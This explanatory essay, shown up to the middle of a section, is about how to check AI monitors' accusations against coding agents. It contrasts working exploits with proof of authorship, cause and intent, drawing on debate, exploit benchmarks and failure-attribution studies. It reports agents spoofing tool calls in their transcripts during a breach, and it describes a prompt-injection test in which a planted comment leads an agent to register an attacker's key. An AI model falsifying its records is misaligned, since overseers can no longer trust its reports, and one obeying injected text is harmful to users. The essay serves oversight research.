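# Proving that an AI agent caused or intended a harm, and not only that the harm was possible

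## Accusations backed by a working demonstration

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a command line or a web browser. Companies and researchers increasingly use a second AI system, called a monitor or watchdog, to review what an agent does and report danger to humans. One proposal for making those reports trustworthy is to require every accusation to include a working demonstration, meaning a program or test that a human can run to see the harm happen. The demonstration shows that the harm is possible. Separate evidence is needed for each of the further claims that the accused agent took the action, that the action caused the harm, and that the agent intended the harm.

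### Agents, transcripts and monitors

An agent is built around a language model. The model reads the task, writes out some reasoning (its chain of thought) and issues a tool call, which is a single command or request to an outside program, such as to open a file, run tests or fetch a page. The program returns the result as text, the model reads it, and the loop repeats. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, define an agent by this loop and by its freedom to decide how to do the task.

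An agent's trajectory is the full sequence of what it read, reasoned, did and got back during one run. The transcript is the stored record of it. Investigators have to distinguish the two because a transcript can be incomplete or false. Both problems occurred in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers examined about 1,300 transcripts for METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. In about 7%, the agent had spoofed some tool calls, so the transcript showed a different command from the one that ran. However, every case the researchers found was a small and obvious test of the technique.

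Transcripts are also very long. One coding task can involve dozens of file reads, shell commands and reasoning steps, according to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), and a long task can run past 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), most of them irrelevant to any given failure. *Graphectory Viewer* (2026) reports that 3,973 runs of two coding agents on a standard set of software repairs averaged 35,664 lines and about 3 million characters each. In ordinary English prose, that many characters would make roughly half a million words and take more than thirty hours to read. One agent, paired with one model, averaged over 10 million characters. Each of these runs covered a single repair, but agents now run for hours or days at a stretch, as *Taxi* (2026) notes.

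Dubois and colleagues call reading every transcript in a large dataset impractical and recommend samples, keyword searches and AI readers. The Hugging Face investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents because many of their transcripts ran to millions of tokens. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of them reported nonexistent differences between two datasets, but METR still judged that the work would have been completely infeasible in the time available without the agents.

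A monitor does this kind of reading routinely, either while the agent works or afterwards. *Telling FIBS* (2026), a study of ways to detect sabotage by AI agents, gives its monitor a prompt with the user's task and the transcript so far, including the agent's messages, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results. The monitor's instructions are to look for anything the user did not ask for or would not want, such as moving money, sharing information or weakening a protection. It reasons through the transcript and then gives a suspicion score from 0 to 100.

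### Why a bare accusation is hard to check

Suppose a monitor gives a transcript a score of 90. To check that score, a human has to go back to the transcript, which they could not read in the first place. The monitor can add a written explanation, which helps if it points to a particular line, but even a clear, well-organised explanation can be wrong.

Software maintainers have long faced this problem with reports of vulnerabilities, which are flaws that let people do things in a system that they should not be able to do. Many organisations pay for good reports through bug bounties. Language models made such reports easy to write. *Ulysses* (2026) cites curl, a widely used program for transferring files, whose public bounty scheme reported that about 20% of the vulnerabilities it received were false ones generated by AI. These reports were fluent and plausible but included nothing a maintainer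 could run. *AI Slop and Hallucinations in Vulnerability Assessment* (2026), a survey of the problem, describes fluency as a stand-in for credibility. It cites Kabir and colleagues (2024), who found that readers preferred AI-written explanations for their clarity and structure even when the explanations were incorrect.

A model may invent where in the code a flaw is, or a condition that an attacker would need, and a maintainer then wastes time searching for something that is not there. *Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (2026) warns that if a second AI judges the report, the report itself may sway it, and it will struggle to recognise an invented claim unless it checks the code. Many reports never get an answer. *Copilot or Culprit?* (2026), a study of bug reports on the code-sharing site GitHub, found that AI-involved reports are becoming more complete and reliable. Yet bugs that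 AI had discovered drew fewer replies from maintainers, and 96 of 160 reports closed within 90 days had no clear verdict.

The remedy in software security is to ask for an exploit, a program or series of steps that uses the vulnerability. Security researchers also call it a proof of concept or, for ordinary bugs, a reproducer. The accuser attaches it to the accusation as a demonstration, and the maintainer runs it on a spare machine to see whether the protected file opens or the program crashes. The result doesn't depend on the accuser's honesty or skill, so the maintainer needs neither to trust the accuser nor to follow the reasoning that led to the discovery. GitHub moved in this direction in May 2026, when it revised its bounty scheme to cut down on low-effort and AI-generated reports and asked for proofs of concept that show a real threat.

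A working demonstration supports an accusation only if someone other than the accuser runs it. An AI that writes a demonstration may also invent the results of running it, so *AnyPoC* (2026) has a separate checker rerun the test in a fresh environment. Maintainers in the *Copilot or Culprit?* sample rejected 23.53% of AI-generated reproducers, compared with 5.14% of others. Even a successful run doesn't settle every question about the flaw. *Reproducer Synthesis for AI-Reported Bugs in the Linux Kernel* (2026) says a runnable proof strongly supports a bug report and makes the report easier to assess and act on, but does not call the proof a complete verifier.

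### Where the idea came from

Research on AI safety reached a similar idea from a different problem, the worry that AI systems would come to do work too difficult for humans to judge. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a game for that situation. Two AIs each answer a question, then take turns making short statements. A human judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information, and one side's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie", which the paper treats as something to test in each setting.

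"AI safety via debate" explains the appeal of its game with an analogy from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that sorts problems by how hard they are to solve. A judge H with limited time can answer an easy question q alone, by working out H(q). For a harder question, the judge cannot find the answer but can check it once someone supplies the right piece of evidence x, called a witness. The claim then has the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) is true". For example, a sudoku is slow to solve, but a finished grid is quick to check. An exploit fits the same form because running it takes a few minutes, even though finding it may take great skill.

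Debate goes further by letting an opponent reply, so that the claim becomes "there is an x such that, for every reply y, H(q, x, y) is true", and so on for as many rounds as the judge can follow. Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Alice says how many primes there are below a very large number, and how many are in each half of the range. If her total is false, her count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this on the disputed half until they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. This lets the judge catch a false total even though the judge could never have counted the primes.

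The facts shown to the judge must be real. Irving and colleagues remark that two AIs cannot usefully debate how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. In their small experiment, two agents argued over a handwritten digit by revealing a few of its pixels to a simple image classifier. With six pixels, debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) report in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* that debate has generally improved the verdicts of human and AI judges, with exceptions where there were fewer rounds or where the judges already knew more of what the debaters knew. They also describe obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can feasibly find, and they do not think debate yet supports a strong case that a system is safe. A demonstration avoids some of these problems because the judge watches an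 event instead of following a long argument.

Holden Karnofsky describes a looser idea, which he calls "AI checks and balances", in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, on his blog Cold Takes. He uses an analogy from the researcher Ajeya Cotra, in which an eight-year-old has inherited a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, knowing that some of the candidates are manipulative. The child might have the candidates examine one another, and then need to verify only basic factual claims. Karnofsky suggests training some AIs to find, expose and patch security vulnerabilities, and rewarding auditor AIs for different things from the AIs they audit. He also suggests that relatively safe AIs might produce "convincing demonstrations of the risks". The scheme could fail, he writes, if the AIs coordinate against the humans or if their dispute becomes too hard for humans to judge.

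*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that OpenAI trained to write comments on errors in code. To create test cases with known answers, the researchers paid programmers to plant subtle bugs in code that ChatGPT had written and record them. Other paid reviewers, with a median of five years' experience in Python, spent around fifty minutes looking for faults in each example. CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than these reviewers did.

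CriticGPT and the other models also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than the human reviewers did, and people working with CriticGPT fell in between. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also contained more false claims. McAleese and colleagues described the rate of spurious complaints as "still quite high" after their improvements. The code snippets were short and the model is now old, so the figures are weak evidence about a monitor in 2026. But anyone who tunes a monitor to miss fewer problems should expect the same trade-off, and here each false report wrongly accuses an agent.

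In an example from OpenAI's *Finding GPT-4's mistakes with GPT-4*, a program is supposed to open files only inside a folder called /safedir, and it checks whether the file's path begins with "/safedir". CriticGPT, which wrote its criticism as text, commented that the check was insecure. A reader can weigh that comment, or can test it by creating a second folder called /safedir-private, putting a file in it and seeing whether the program opens it. Under a demonstration requirement, the accuser has to prepare that test.

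### Four claims and an invented case

The running example is an invented case. Two coding agents, A and B, work at a company and share a service account, a login used by software rather than a person. At 02:14, customer data leaves the company. The monitor accuses A, and its accusation includes a script that copies the data through an unprotected debug address, a web address for testing that anyone who finds it can use.

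If an engineer runs the script and the customer data comes out, it is tempting to regard the matter as closed. The accusation, though, contains four claims:

1. The harm is possible.
2. The agent did the act.
3. The act caused the harm.
4. The agent aimed at the harm.

The script bears directly on whether the harm is possible, because one working example is enough to prove that it is. The other three claims concern what one agent did on one night, and a script that the monitor wrote afterwards cannot show that.

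The working script is not evidence that A, rather than B, took the data, because B can also reach the debug address and both agents use the same account. Investigators can measure how well evidence separates two suspects with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accused is guilty than if it is innocent. The script is as likely to work if B took the data as if A did, so its ratio between the two agents is 1, and it gives no reason to suspect one over the other. A monitor that was framing A could attach the same script. Evidence about A has to come from A's own recorded actions, for instance through a replay, in which investigators run those actions again in a restored copy of the environment.

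Even if A did use the debug address that night, the data that left at 02:14 may have gone out some other way. Philosophers and lawyers call the event that produced a particular harm its actual cause, as distinct from events that could have produced it. The usual test is to ask what would have happened without that event. With software, investigators can sometimes test this with a counterfactual rerun, in which they repeat the case with one thing changed and see whether the outcome changes.

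Intent, finally, is the outcome an agent acted to bring about, as opposed to a side effect or an accident. A might have copied the data carelessly during an ordinary task and so caused the harm without intending it. Or A might have tried to take the data and failed, while B's copy was the one that got out. So proving a later claim of the four does not prove the earlier ones, and an investigator who has established what A intended may still be wrong about what A caused.

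The company's response should depend on which of the claims it can support. The script alone justifies closing the debug address that same morning, whoever took the data. Shutting down A is a separate decision, because if B was responsible, the company would remove the wrong agent and leave B running on the same account.

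## What a working exploit proves

A program can check whether an exploit works without relying on human judgment. In the case of the leaked customer data, the checker would build a clean copy of the company's service inside a container, a closed software environment that begins in the same state every time. It would plant a random string among the customer records, run the monitor's script from a separate container and search the output for the string. If the string appears, the script got data out of the copy, because its author could not have known the string in advance. The checker would then run the script against a second copy with the debug address closed, where the script must fail for the exploit to pass the check.

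The second run tests whether the script succeeded because of the flaw the monitor described. If the string still comes out when the debug address is closed, the leak is real, but the data is leaving by another route and the monitor has described the wrong flaw.

The checker looks for different evidence depending on the flaw. Many serious flaws are memory errors, in which a program reads or writes outside the space reserved for it. To catch these, testers build the program with a sanitizer, a tool that adds checks at risky operations. If a check fails, the sanitizer crashes the program and produces a detailed report. An attack on a website often leaves the program running normally, so the checker instead looks for a changed file, a private record that was exposed or an account with powers it should not have.

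### Results from benchmarks and a competition

*CyberGym* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) applied the patched-copy test to 1,507 real flaws from 188 software projects. An AI agent received a description of a flaw and the unrepaired code, and had to write an input that triggered the flaw. The input counted only if it crashed the unrepaired version but not the version the developers had repaired. The best agents succeeded about 20% of the time in 2025.

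The second condition mattered because agents trying to reproduce one flaw sometimes triggered a different one, and some of their inputs crashed the repaired version too. Wang and colleagues investigated these inputs and found 17 incomplete repairs and 10 previously unknown flaws. A checker that ran only the old version would have accepted all of these inputs as proof of the flaw in the description.

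Newer models produce working exploits far more often. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) gave agents only the code and asked them to find a flaw, demonstrate it and repair it, across 920 tasks in 139 projects. The agents were not told that each task had a known flaw. OpenAI's GPT-5.4, with a budget of $10 and 90 minutes per task, produced a crash in 67.9% of tasks. In 65.9% of tasks, it also wrote a repair that stopped its own crash and passed the project's ordinary tests. But its repair stopped the crash from the known flaw in only 22.2% of tasks. So in about two-thirds of the tasks where its repair stopped its own crash and passed the tests, GPT-5.4 had apparently found and fixed something other than the known flaw.

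Shi and colleagues rightly count these as genuine discoveries, since nobody had told the agent which flaw to find. Large projects contain many flaws, and one mistake in the code can surface in several ways. But the gap is a reason for caution when making an accusation, because a capable monitor that searches a large system for a way to cause a harm will often find one, and it may not be how the harm happened.

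*AXE* (Sajadi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tries to turn reports of website flaws into working attacks. Each report gives only a suspected type of flaw and a location in the code. One part of the system plans, one reads the source code and one carries out the attack. A separate evaluator checks the effects on the target. In one case, the reported flaw was in a website plugin for user profiles. The system first tried to register a new user as an administrator, but failed because the registration form required a one-time code. It then read the source code, fetched a one-time code and submitted the complete form. This created the account, and the evaluator confirmed that it had administrator powers.

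AXE confirmed 12 of 40 known flaws (30%) using GPT-4o, which was already an old model. When Sajadi and colleagues followed AXE's written instructions in a fresh environment, 11 of the 12 attacks worked again. The instructions for the twelfth differed from what AXE had done. Sajadi and colleagues claim that a confirmed exploit guarantees that the target is exploitable, which seems fair for the effects their evaluator tests. They do not claim that a failed attempt guarantees the opposite, so a human still needs to review any report that AXE could not confirm.

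An automatic code scanner had flagged nine places where Letta, an open-source platform for AI agents, might run code supplied by an attacker. In a trial, AXE produced working attacks from four of these warnings. Three of the attacks used the same known flaw, although the warnings were for three different places in the code. The code flagged by the fourth warning was harmless as written, because a fixed list limited what it could load, but AXE found and exploited a separate flaw while exploring the surrounding code. Anyone who saw only that warning and the working attack would have concluded that the warning was correct.

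The largest test of the method so far was the final of the AI Cyber Challenge in August 2025, run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) analysed the competition using its database, the teams' code and talks with everyone involved. Seven teams' systems ran without human help for about 143 hours. The scored part covered 48 software projects containing 63 flaws. The organisers wrote most of these flaws by hand so that they could not have been in any AI model's training data.

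A system could submit a proof of vulnerability, which was an input that made the program crash or misbehave. *PatchIsland* (2026) adds that the input had to work through the test program the organisers specified. A proof earned one or two points, and a repair earned three to six. The organisers scored each submission by how much work it saved developers, and scored proofs lower because a proof only establishes that the bug exists.

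The organisers also sent out 13 warnings from code scanners, of which 8 were genuine and 5 false, and asked the systems to judge them. Team Atlanta, which won the competition, judged a warning genuine when it matched one of the team's own proofs. It matched proofs to two of the five false warnings. The systems that relied on proofs had no way to call a warning false, because no exploit can demonstrate that a flaw is absent. Two systems that relied on a language model's judgement instead got 10 and 9 of the 13 right. The sample is small, and mismatches were rare when one system produced both the proof and the repair. Zhang and colleagues found only one submission with a true mismatch among the 99 that linked related findings. A mismatch seems more likely when the accusation and the proof come from different sources.

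Machine checks also miss real flaws. One planted flaw caused a crash only on the second run. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but some teams' systems ran it once, got no crash and discarded a valid proof. Another flaw, an arithmetic error in a video decoder, needed a different sanitizer from the usual one, and only one team handled it correctly. Teams also submitted inaccurate proofs. Theori, which came third, had an accuracy of only 61.8%, although most teams scored above 80%.

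### What a successful run leaves open

If the monitor's script passes every check, the company knows that customer data can leave through the debug address, but it still has to determine whether A could have done what the script does.

A may not have had the same access as the monitor. The monitor might have learned the debug address from a configuration file that A had no permission to open, or run its script from a part of the network that A could not reach. AXE, for example, confirmed 12 of 40 flaws when it had the source code and the report's details, but only 4 without them. So an exploit by a monitor that can read everything is weak evidence of what an agent with less access could have done.

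Even an agent with the right access may not have known about the flaw. A monitor that searches for hours after an incident, knowing that data went missing and roughly when, can find the flaw much more easily than an agent that was fixing a billing page at the time. Wang and colleagues account for this difference in their benchmark by giving agents four levels of help. At the lowest level, the agent gets only the code. At the highest, it also gets a description of the flaw, a record of where the program crashed and the developers' repair. An exploit written with all that help is poor evidence of what an agent would have found without it.

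An exploit also has preconditions, things that must already be true for it to work. Sajadi and colleagues studied 25 of AXE's failures and found unmet preconditions in 11. In five, AXE ignored a need to log in or hold a particular role, and in three it ignored a setting. In another failure, the attack would have worked only after a request to a different part of the program had loosened restrictions.

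A clean copy can hide this problem, because whoever builds it chooses its settings. Suppose the data leaked at 02:14 and an engineer switched on the debug address at 03:00 to investigate. At 09:00 the monitor writes its script and the checker copies the service as it is then. The script works on the copy, but it would have failed at 02:14 because the debug address was still off. To avoid this mistake, the company has to rebuild the service as it was at 02:14, which it can do only if it kept records of the service's settings.

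Finally, A may have had the access, knowledge and opportunity to exploit the flaw and still not have done so. Coding agents come across exposed passwords and open addresses during ordinary work. Running the monitor's script cannot show whether A used this flaw, whichever copy it runs on.

### General and specific causation

Courts have dealt with a similar gap for decades in cases about toxic substances. For example, a worker who handled a solvent develops a disease and sues the manufacturer. *Differential Etiology*, by Sanders, Faigman and colleagues, explains that the worker must prove both general causation, meaning that exposure to the solvent can cause the disease at all, and specific causation, meaning that it caused this worker's disease. The paper stresses that proof of general causation is not enough.

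American judges have a handbook for such evidence, the *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence*. A chapter in its third edition, *Reference Guide on Epidemiology* (Green, Freedman and Gordis, 2011), links the study of disease in groups of people to general causation, meaning whether a substance can cause the disease. Much of that chapter carried over into the current edition, according to *The 4th Reference Manual's Treatment of Genetic Causes of Disease* (Tortini, 2026), a post on a lawyer's blog.

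A working exploit is evidence of general causation, meaning that it can cause this kind of harm. It may be better evidence than courts usually get, because an engineer can run a script on a spare copy of the system as often as needed, while nobody can ethically give workers a solvent to see who falls ill. But it doesn't establish what caused the harm in a particular case.

The handbook's current edition, the National Academies and Federal Judicial Center's *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), also separates the effect of a dose, which toxicologists study, from the dose a person actually received, which exposure scientists estimate. In the company's case, the exploit is comparable to the toxicology evidence because it shows what an attack can do. The equivalent of estimating exposure is working out which addresses A contacted that night, with what permissions, and how much data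 came back.

In many ordinary accidents, showing that something could have caused a harm almost settles whether it did. When a passenger breaks a leg in a car crash, everyone knows that crashes break legs, and there is seldom another explanation to rule out. The cause of a disease that appears years after exposure is harder to establish, because other things could have produced it. A leak from a busy company's servers is more like the disease, because many programs share the same accounts and addresses, and the data could have left in several ways.

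### How much a script should change the odds

Bayes' rule says how far a piece of evidence should move a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which compare the chance that something is true with the chance that it is false. A 1% chance of guilt means odds of 1 to 99. In this form the rule is a single multiplication:

**odds of guilt after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio**

Suppose that 1% of a monitor's accusations are correct before anyone considers its scripts, and that it finds a working script in 95% of cases where the agent is guilty and 60% of cases where the agent is innocent, because the flaw exists either way. The likelihood ratio is 95/60, or about 1.58. A working script therefore raises the odds of guilt from 1/99 to about 0.016, and the probability from 1% to about 1.6%.

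At the same rates, 100 out of 10,000 accusations are correct, and 95 of those come with a working script. The other 9,900 are false, and 5,940 of those also come with a working script. So 6,035 accusations come with a working script, and the agent is guilty in 95 of them.

The ratio here is slightly above 1. It was exactly 1 when the only question was whether A or B took the data, but "innocent" now covers more cases. If A is innocent because B used the same flaw, the script works just as well. Other innocent cases involve no flaw, for instance when an employee exported the data for a good reason and the monitor misread the export. The monitor is less likely to find a working script in those cases, so finding one counts slightly against A.

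All three starting figures are invented, and the result depends much more on some than on others. If the monitor found scripts in 100% of guilty cases instead of 95%, the probability of guilt would rise only to about 1.7%. The starting probability matters a good deal. If other evidence had already put the probability of A's guilt at 30%, the script would raise it to about 40%. The rate of scripts in innocent cases matters most, as the table shows. The table varies that rate and keeps the starting probability at 1% and the rate in guilty cases at 95%.

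| Innocent cases with such a script | Likelihood ratio | Probability of guilt afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.58 | 1.6% |
| 30% | 3.17 | 3.1% |
| 5% | 19 | 16% |
| 1% | 95 | 49% |
| 0.1% | 950 | 91% |

A rate as high as 60% is plausible. GPT-5.4 caused a crash in 67.9% of the tasks in CyberGym-E2E with no hint about where to look. That figure is not an estimate for a company's systems, because every project in the test contained at least one known flaw and a crash is easier to cause than a theft of data. The rate also rises with spending. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 caused crashes in 39.7% of tasks on a $10 budget and in 66.3% when Shi and colleagues removed the spending limit. Better monitors could therefore make this kind of evidence weaker, because a monitor that could find a working exploit in nearly every system would find one for nearly every accused agent, guilty or innocent,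 and the likelihood ratio would fall towards 1.

Failing to find a working script can be stronger evidence than finding one. On the same assumptions, the monitor fails in 5% of guilty cases and 40% of innocent ones. That is a likelihood ratio of one-eighth, which cuts the probability of guilt from 1% to about 0.13%. But this result depends heavily on the assumption that the monitor finds a script in 95% of guilty cases. AXE, with its older model, failed on 28 of 40 flaws that were certainly real, so a failure by a searcher like that is little evidence of innocence.

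### When a demonstration is worth more

The lower rows of the table describe demonstrations that would be hard to produce if the agent were innocent. Suppose the exploit works only with a key that the company issued only to A. This is more specific evidence against A than a general flaw in the system, because few innocent agents would happen to hold the only key to a route the missing data could have taken. The 95% rate for guilty agents would probably fall too, since a guilty agent might have used a more ordinary flaw, but the rate for innocent agents should fall much further. The argument fails if A's key had leaked, or if the data could also have left by a route open to B.

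A working exploit is also stronger evidence when the agent created the flaw. Investigators can test this by running the exploit on the code from just before and just after the agent's change. If the exploit fails on the earlier version and works on the later one, the change made the harm possible. The AI Cyber Challenge used this design in its "delta" tasks, in which the flaw had to appear only after a set of changes.

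Even so, the agent that made the change may not have written the flaw. *PatchIsland* points out that a change may only switch on a feature and so expose a flaw that was already in the code. An investigator who runs only the two versions would then blame A for a mistake that a programmer may have made years earlier. If A did write the flaw, the strength of the evidence depends on the charge. The two runs come close to proving that A made the system unsafe, but they don't show whether it was A who used the flaw to steal the data at 02:14.

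### Are demonstrations useless, then?

A working script raises the probability of guilt only from 1% to 1.6%, so requiring one is hardly worth the trouble as a test of guilt on its own. But the company has other uses for the script.

One use of a working exploit is to answer the claim that the harm was impossible, which a single successful run disproves. The team that runs the database may say that no data can leave without a password. If they are right, the accusation against A fails and nobody needs to read its transcript. But people and AI systems both make such claims too early. In two of the failures that Sajadi and colleagues studied, AXE had declared a flaw unexploitable before it finished looking.

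The script also justifies a repair without any finding of guilt. The AI Cyber Challenge awarded points for finding and fixing flaws, most of which had never harmed anyone. Once the company has closed the debug address, it can run the script again to check whether the repair works.

A repair can pass that last check by stopping the script while leaving the underlying mistake in place. Zhang and colleagues tested two AI repair tools on the competition's flaws and had experts review the repairs that had passed every automatic test. The experts found problems with 20 of 53 repairs from one tool and 26 of 57 from the other. Some of these repairs suppressed the crash without fixing its cause, and others blocked only one of the paths to the flaw. For the company, checking the repair therefore includes finding out why the debug address was open and whether there are others like it.

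Requiring a demonstration also removes some false accusations before a human has to read them. In the example of 10,000 accusations, rejecting every one that lacks a working script would remove 3,960 false accusations, along with 5 of the 100 correct ones. That is worth doing if the figures are roughly right. But 6,035 accusations would remain, and separating the 95 guilty agents from the 5,940 innocent ones takes evidence of what each agent actually did.

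## Matching the demonstration to the agent's recorded actions

To connect A to the missing data, an investigator has to find where in its transcript A did what the monitor's script does. The monitor first identifies and quotes the exact steps in A's trajectory that make up the act. The investigator checks each quotation against the transcript, confirms that the exploit could have worked at that moment, and replays A's own commands in a restored copy of the system. The investigator then compares the traces those commands leave with the traces on the company's servers, and rules out everyone else who had the same access.

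Investigators should do the quickest checks first. A text search takes seconds, while restoring a system as it was at 02:14 can take days, so they should confirm that the accusation quotes the transcript correctly before attempting a replay.

### Naming the exact steps

If the monitor reports only that A "took customer data during the night", an engineer has to read the whole transcript to check the claim. The monitor can make the accusation checkable by reporting that A sent a request to the debug address at step 212, received 40,000 customer records at step 213, and sent them to an outside server at step 215. If step 212 was actually a request for a billing page, the engineer can reject the accusation after reading that one step. Asking for step numbers filters out accusations that fit the general story of the night but don't match any particular action.

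Most of the Hugging Face transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity, and a monitor can't point to a step that isn't in the record. The relevant step may also belong to an earlier run. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) describes how a malicious document that an agent finds in a routine web search can corrupt its long-term memory and change its behaviour weeks later, in an unrelated session. An investigator with only the later transcript would see the changed behaviour but not the document that caused it.

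AI systems asked to find the step that caused a failure often pick the wrong one, even when the record is complete. The usual test is Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* It contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems working on questions that need tools such as a web browser. For each failure, three experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest step at which correcting a mistake would have turned the failure into a success. They made these judgements by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in total, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their answers.

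Zhang, Yin and colleagues then had GPT-4o examine the logs in three ways: reading the whole log at once, going through it step by step until it found a mistake, or repeatedly choosing the half that seemed to contain the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step. Reading the whole log at once worked best for the agent and worst for the step. On short logs, this method found the right step less often than random guessing would. On the longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to 0% accuracy in naming the exact step.

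Newer models do much better. In *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models on Who&When, five of them recent commercial ones. The table compares their best results with chance and GPT-4o's best result from 2025. Short logs average 9 steps and long logs 29.

| | Chance | GPT-4o (2025) | Best model (October 2026) |
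|---|---|---|---|
| Right agent, short logs | 29.1% | 54.3% | 66.7% (Opus 5) |
| Right step, short logs | 19.1% | 25.5% | 52.4% (GPT-5.6 Terra) |
| Right agent, long logs | 12.0% | 55.2% | 82.1% (Opus 5) |
| Right step, long logs | 4.2% | 8.8% | 39.3% (Opus 4.8) |

The comparison is rough, because Zheng and colleagues appear to have tested on only part of the benchmark. Their percentages fit sets of 63 short logs and 28 long ones. If so, Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 at naming the step in long logs, 39.3% to 35.7%, is a difference of one log. Still, the best model misidentified the step in about six out of ten long logs, and 29 steps is short for an agent that runs overnight.

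The predicted step can also be far from the true one. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured this distance for predictions made with a small model, Qwen-7B. On the long logs, many predictions were off by more than 30 steps, so an engineer who checked a few steps on either side would not have found the mistake.

The original error is hard to locate partly because it spreads through many later steps, which all look wrong too. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, try to separate the step where an error began from the steps that only passed it on. Their system traces the failure backwards, picks up to four candidate steps and asks a language model whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. They report identifying the step more accurately than the previous best method, by 3.45 percentage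 points on long logs and 4.40 on short ones.

Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen 7B as it read the logs. The classifier picked the right step in 47.6% of short logs, while the same model reached only 14.3% when asked directly, even with the best of three prompting methods. A monitor could use a classifier like this to decide where to look, but it would still have to quote the step, because an engineer can't check a classifier's score against the transcript.

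Every log in the Who&When benchmark contains a failure and an agent to blame for it, so a model never has to conclude that no agent was responsible. In this respect the benchmark is easier than judging a real accusation, and good scores on it are weak evidence of how often a monitor would accuse an agent when none was responsible.

### Checking quotations word for word

A program can remove invented evidence by comparing each quotation in the accusation with the transcript, character by character. This takes almost no compute. *ASPIRE* (He, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines this check with a strict limit on what a language model may decide.

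ASPIRE tests agents for prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in material an agent will read. It plants the hidden text, sends the agent an ordinary request and records what happens. In one test, the user asked an agent to look over a code repository. ASPIRE had planted a comment there, formatted as a table of settings, that listed an attacker's access key as awaiting registration. The agent read the comment and registered the key on the user's account, which would have given the attacker lasting access to all the user's private repositories.

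ASPIRE uses fixed rules to decide whether such a test has confirmed a vulnerability. The rules check whether the agent called the relevant tool with the right details and whether the expected change occurred. The trajectory must also link the hidden text to the result. In the repository test, the link is easy to follow because the same key appears in the comment the agent read and in the command it issued.

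A language model acts as judge, but it cannot confirm a vulnerability. It reads the last part of the trajectory and the results of the rules, which set a ceiling on its verdict. If the agent called the tool with the attacker's details but nothing changed, the judge can report at most partial success. If the case is confirmed, the judge may explain why the agent complied. Otherwise, it must leave that part of its report empty. It must quote verbatim and give the source of each quotation.

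A monitor that accuses agents could work under the same limits, although its rules would be harder to write. He and colleagues know what to look for because their system chose the harm and planted the text. The company starts with missing data and has to write its rules afterwards, when it could easily write rules that A's transcript happens to satisfy. Setting the rules for each kind of harm before any incident would be safer.

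An accurate quotation can still mislead. The words "send all customer records" might come from a web page that A read and ignored, or from a plan that A wrote and then dropped. The accusation therefore has to show whether the model, a tool or an outside page produced the quoted line, and the engineer has to read the steps around it. A quotation from a forged transcript would also pass the check, because the program compares the quotation only with the record.

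### Showing that the exploit could have worked then

The investigator next lists the exploit's preconditions and looks for evidence that each one held at 02:14. For the debug address, this means a settings record showing the address was enabled, a permissions record showing A's account could reach it, and an earlier step in the transcript where A learned it existed. If the address never appears in anything A read before step 212, either A guessed it or the transcript is incomplete or false.

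These checks would reveal that an engineer had switched on the debug address only at 03:00, but they depend on clocks, which often disagree. Suppose A's request went out at 02:14 and the settings record shows the debug address coming on at 02:17, apparently too late for A to have used it. If the machine that keeps the settings record runs five minutes fast, the address actually came on at 02:12, and A could have used it. To find the difference between two clocks, the investigator looks for an event that both machines recorded, such as a request with a unique number, and compares the two times.

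### Replaying the agent's own commands

In a replay, the investigator restores a copy of the system as it was before step 212, runs A's recorded commands in order instead of the monitor's script, and compares each result with the one in the transcript.

To test what A's recorded commands did that night, the investigator replays them rather than asking the language model behind A what to do next. The model can choose different commands each time it faces the same situation, so asking it again would show what A tends to do.

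Suppose A requested only a status page from the debug address at step 212. The monitor's script downloads the whole customer table from that address, but replaying A's request returns two lines of text and no customer data. A hasty reader might have called the two a match because the script and the transcript both mention the debug address. A replay can also reveal that a transcript shows a different command from the one that ran, as some of the Hugging Face transcripts did, because the replay's results may differ from those in the transcript.

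Replays often fail for mundane reasons. A password may have expired, a website may have changed, or A may have relied on a file it created in a step missing from the transcript. The investigator can avoid some of these problems by using the responses stored in the transcript instead of contacting the outside service again. But the investigator must then assume those responses are true, because the replay no longer tests them. If the replay fails partway through, the investigator learns little about A either way.

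### Comparing the traces

A successful replay leaves traces on the restored copy, and the investigator compares them with the company's server logs from that night. Suppose A's commands fetch 40,000 records in eight requests of 5,000 each. If the real server logged eight requests of that size from 02:14, the match is close. If it logged one request for a file three times as large, A may have done something similar, but its commands don't account for the data that left the server.

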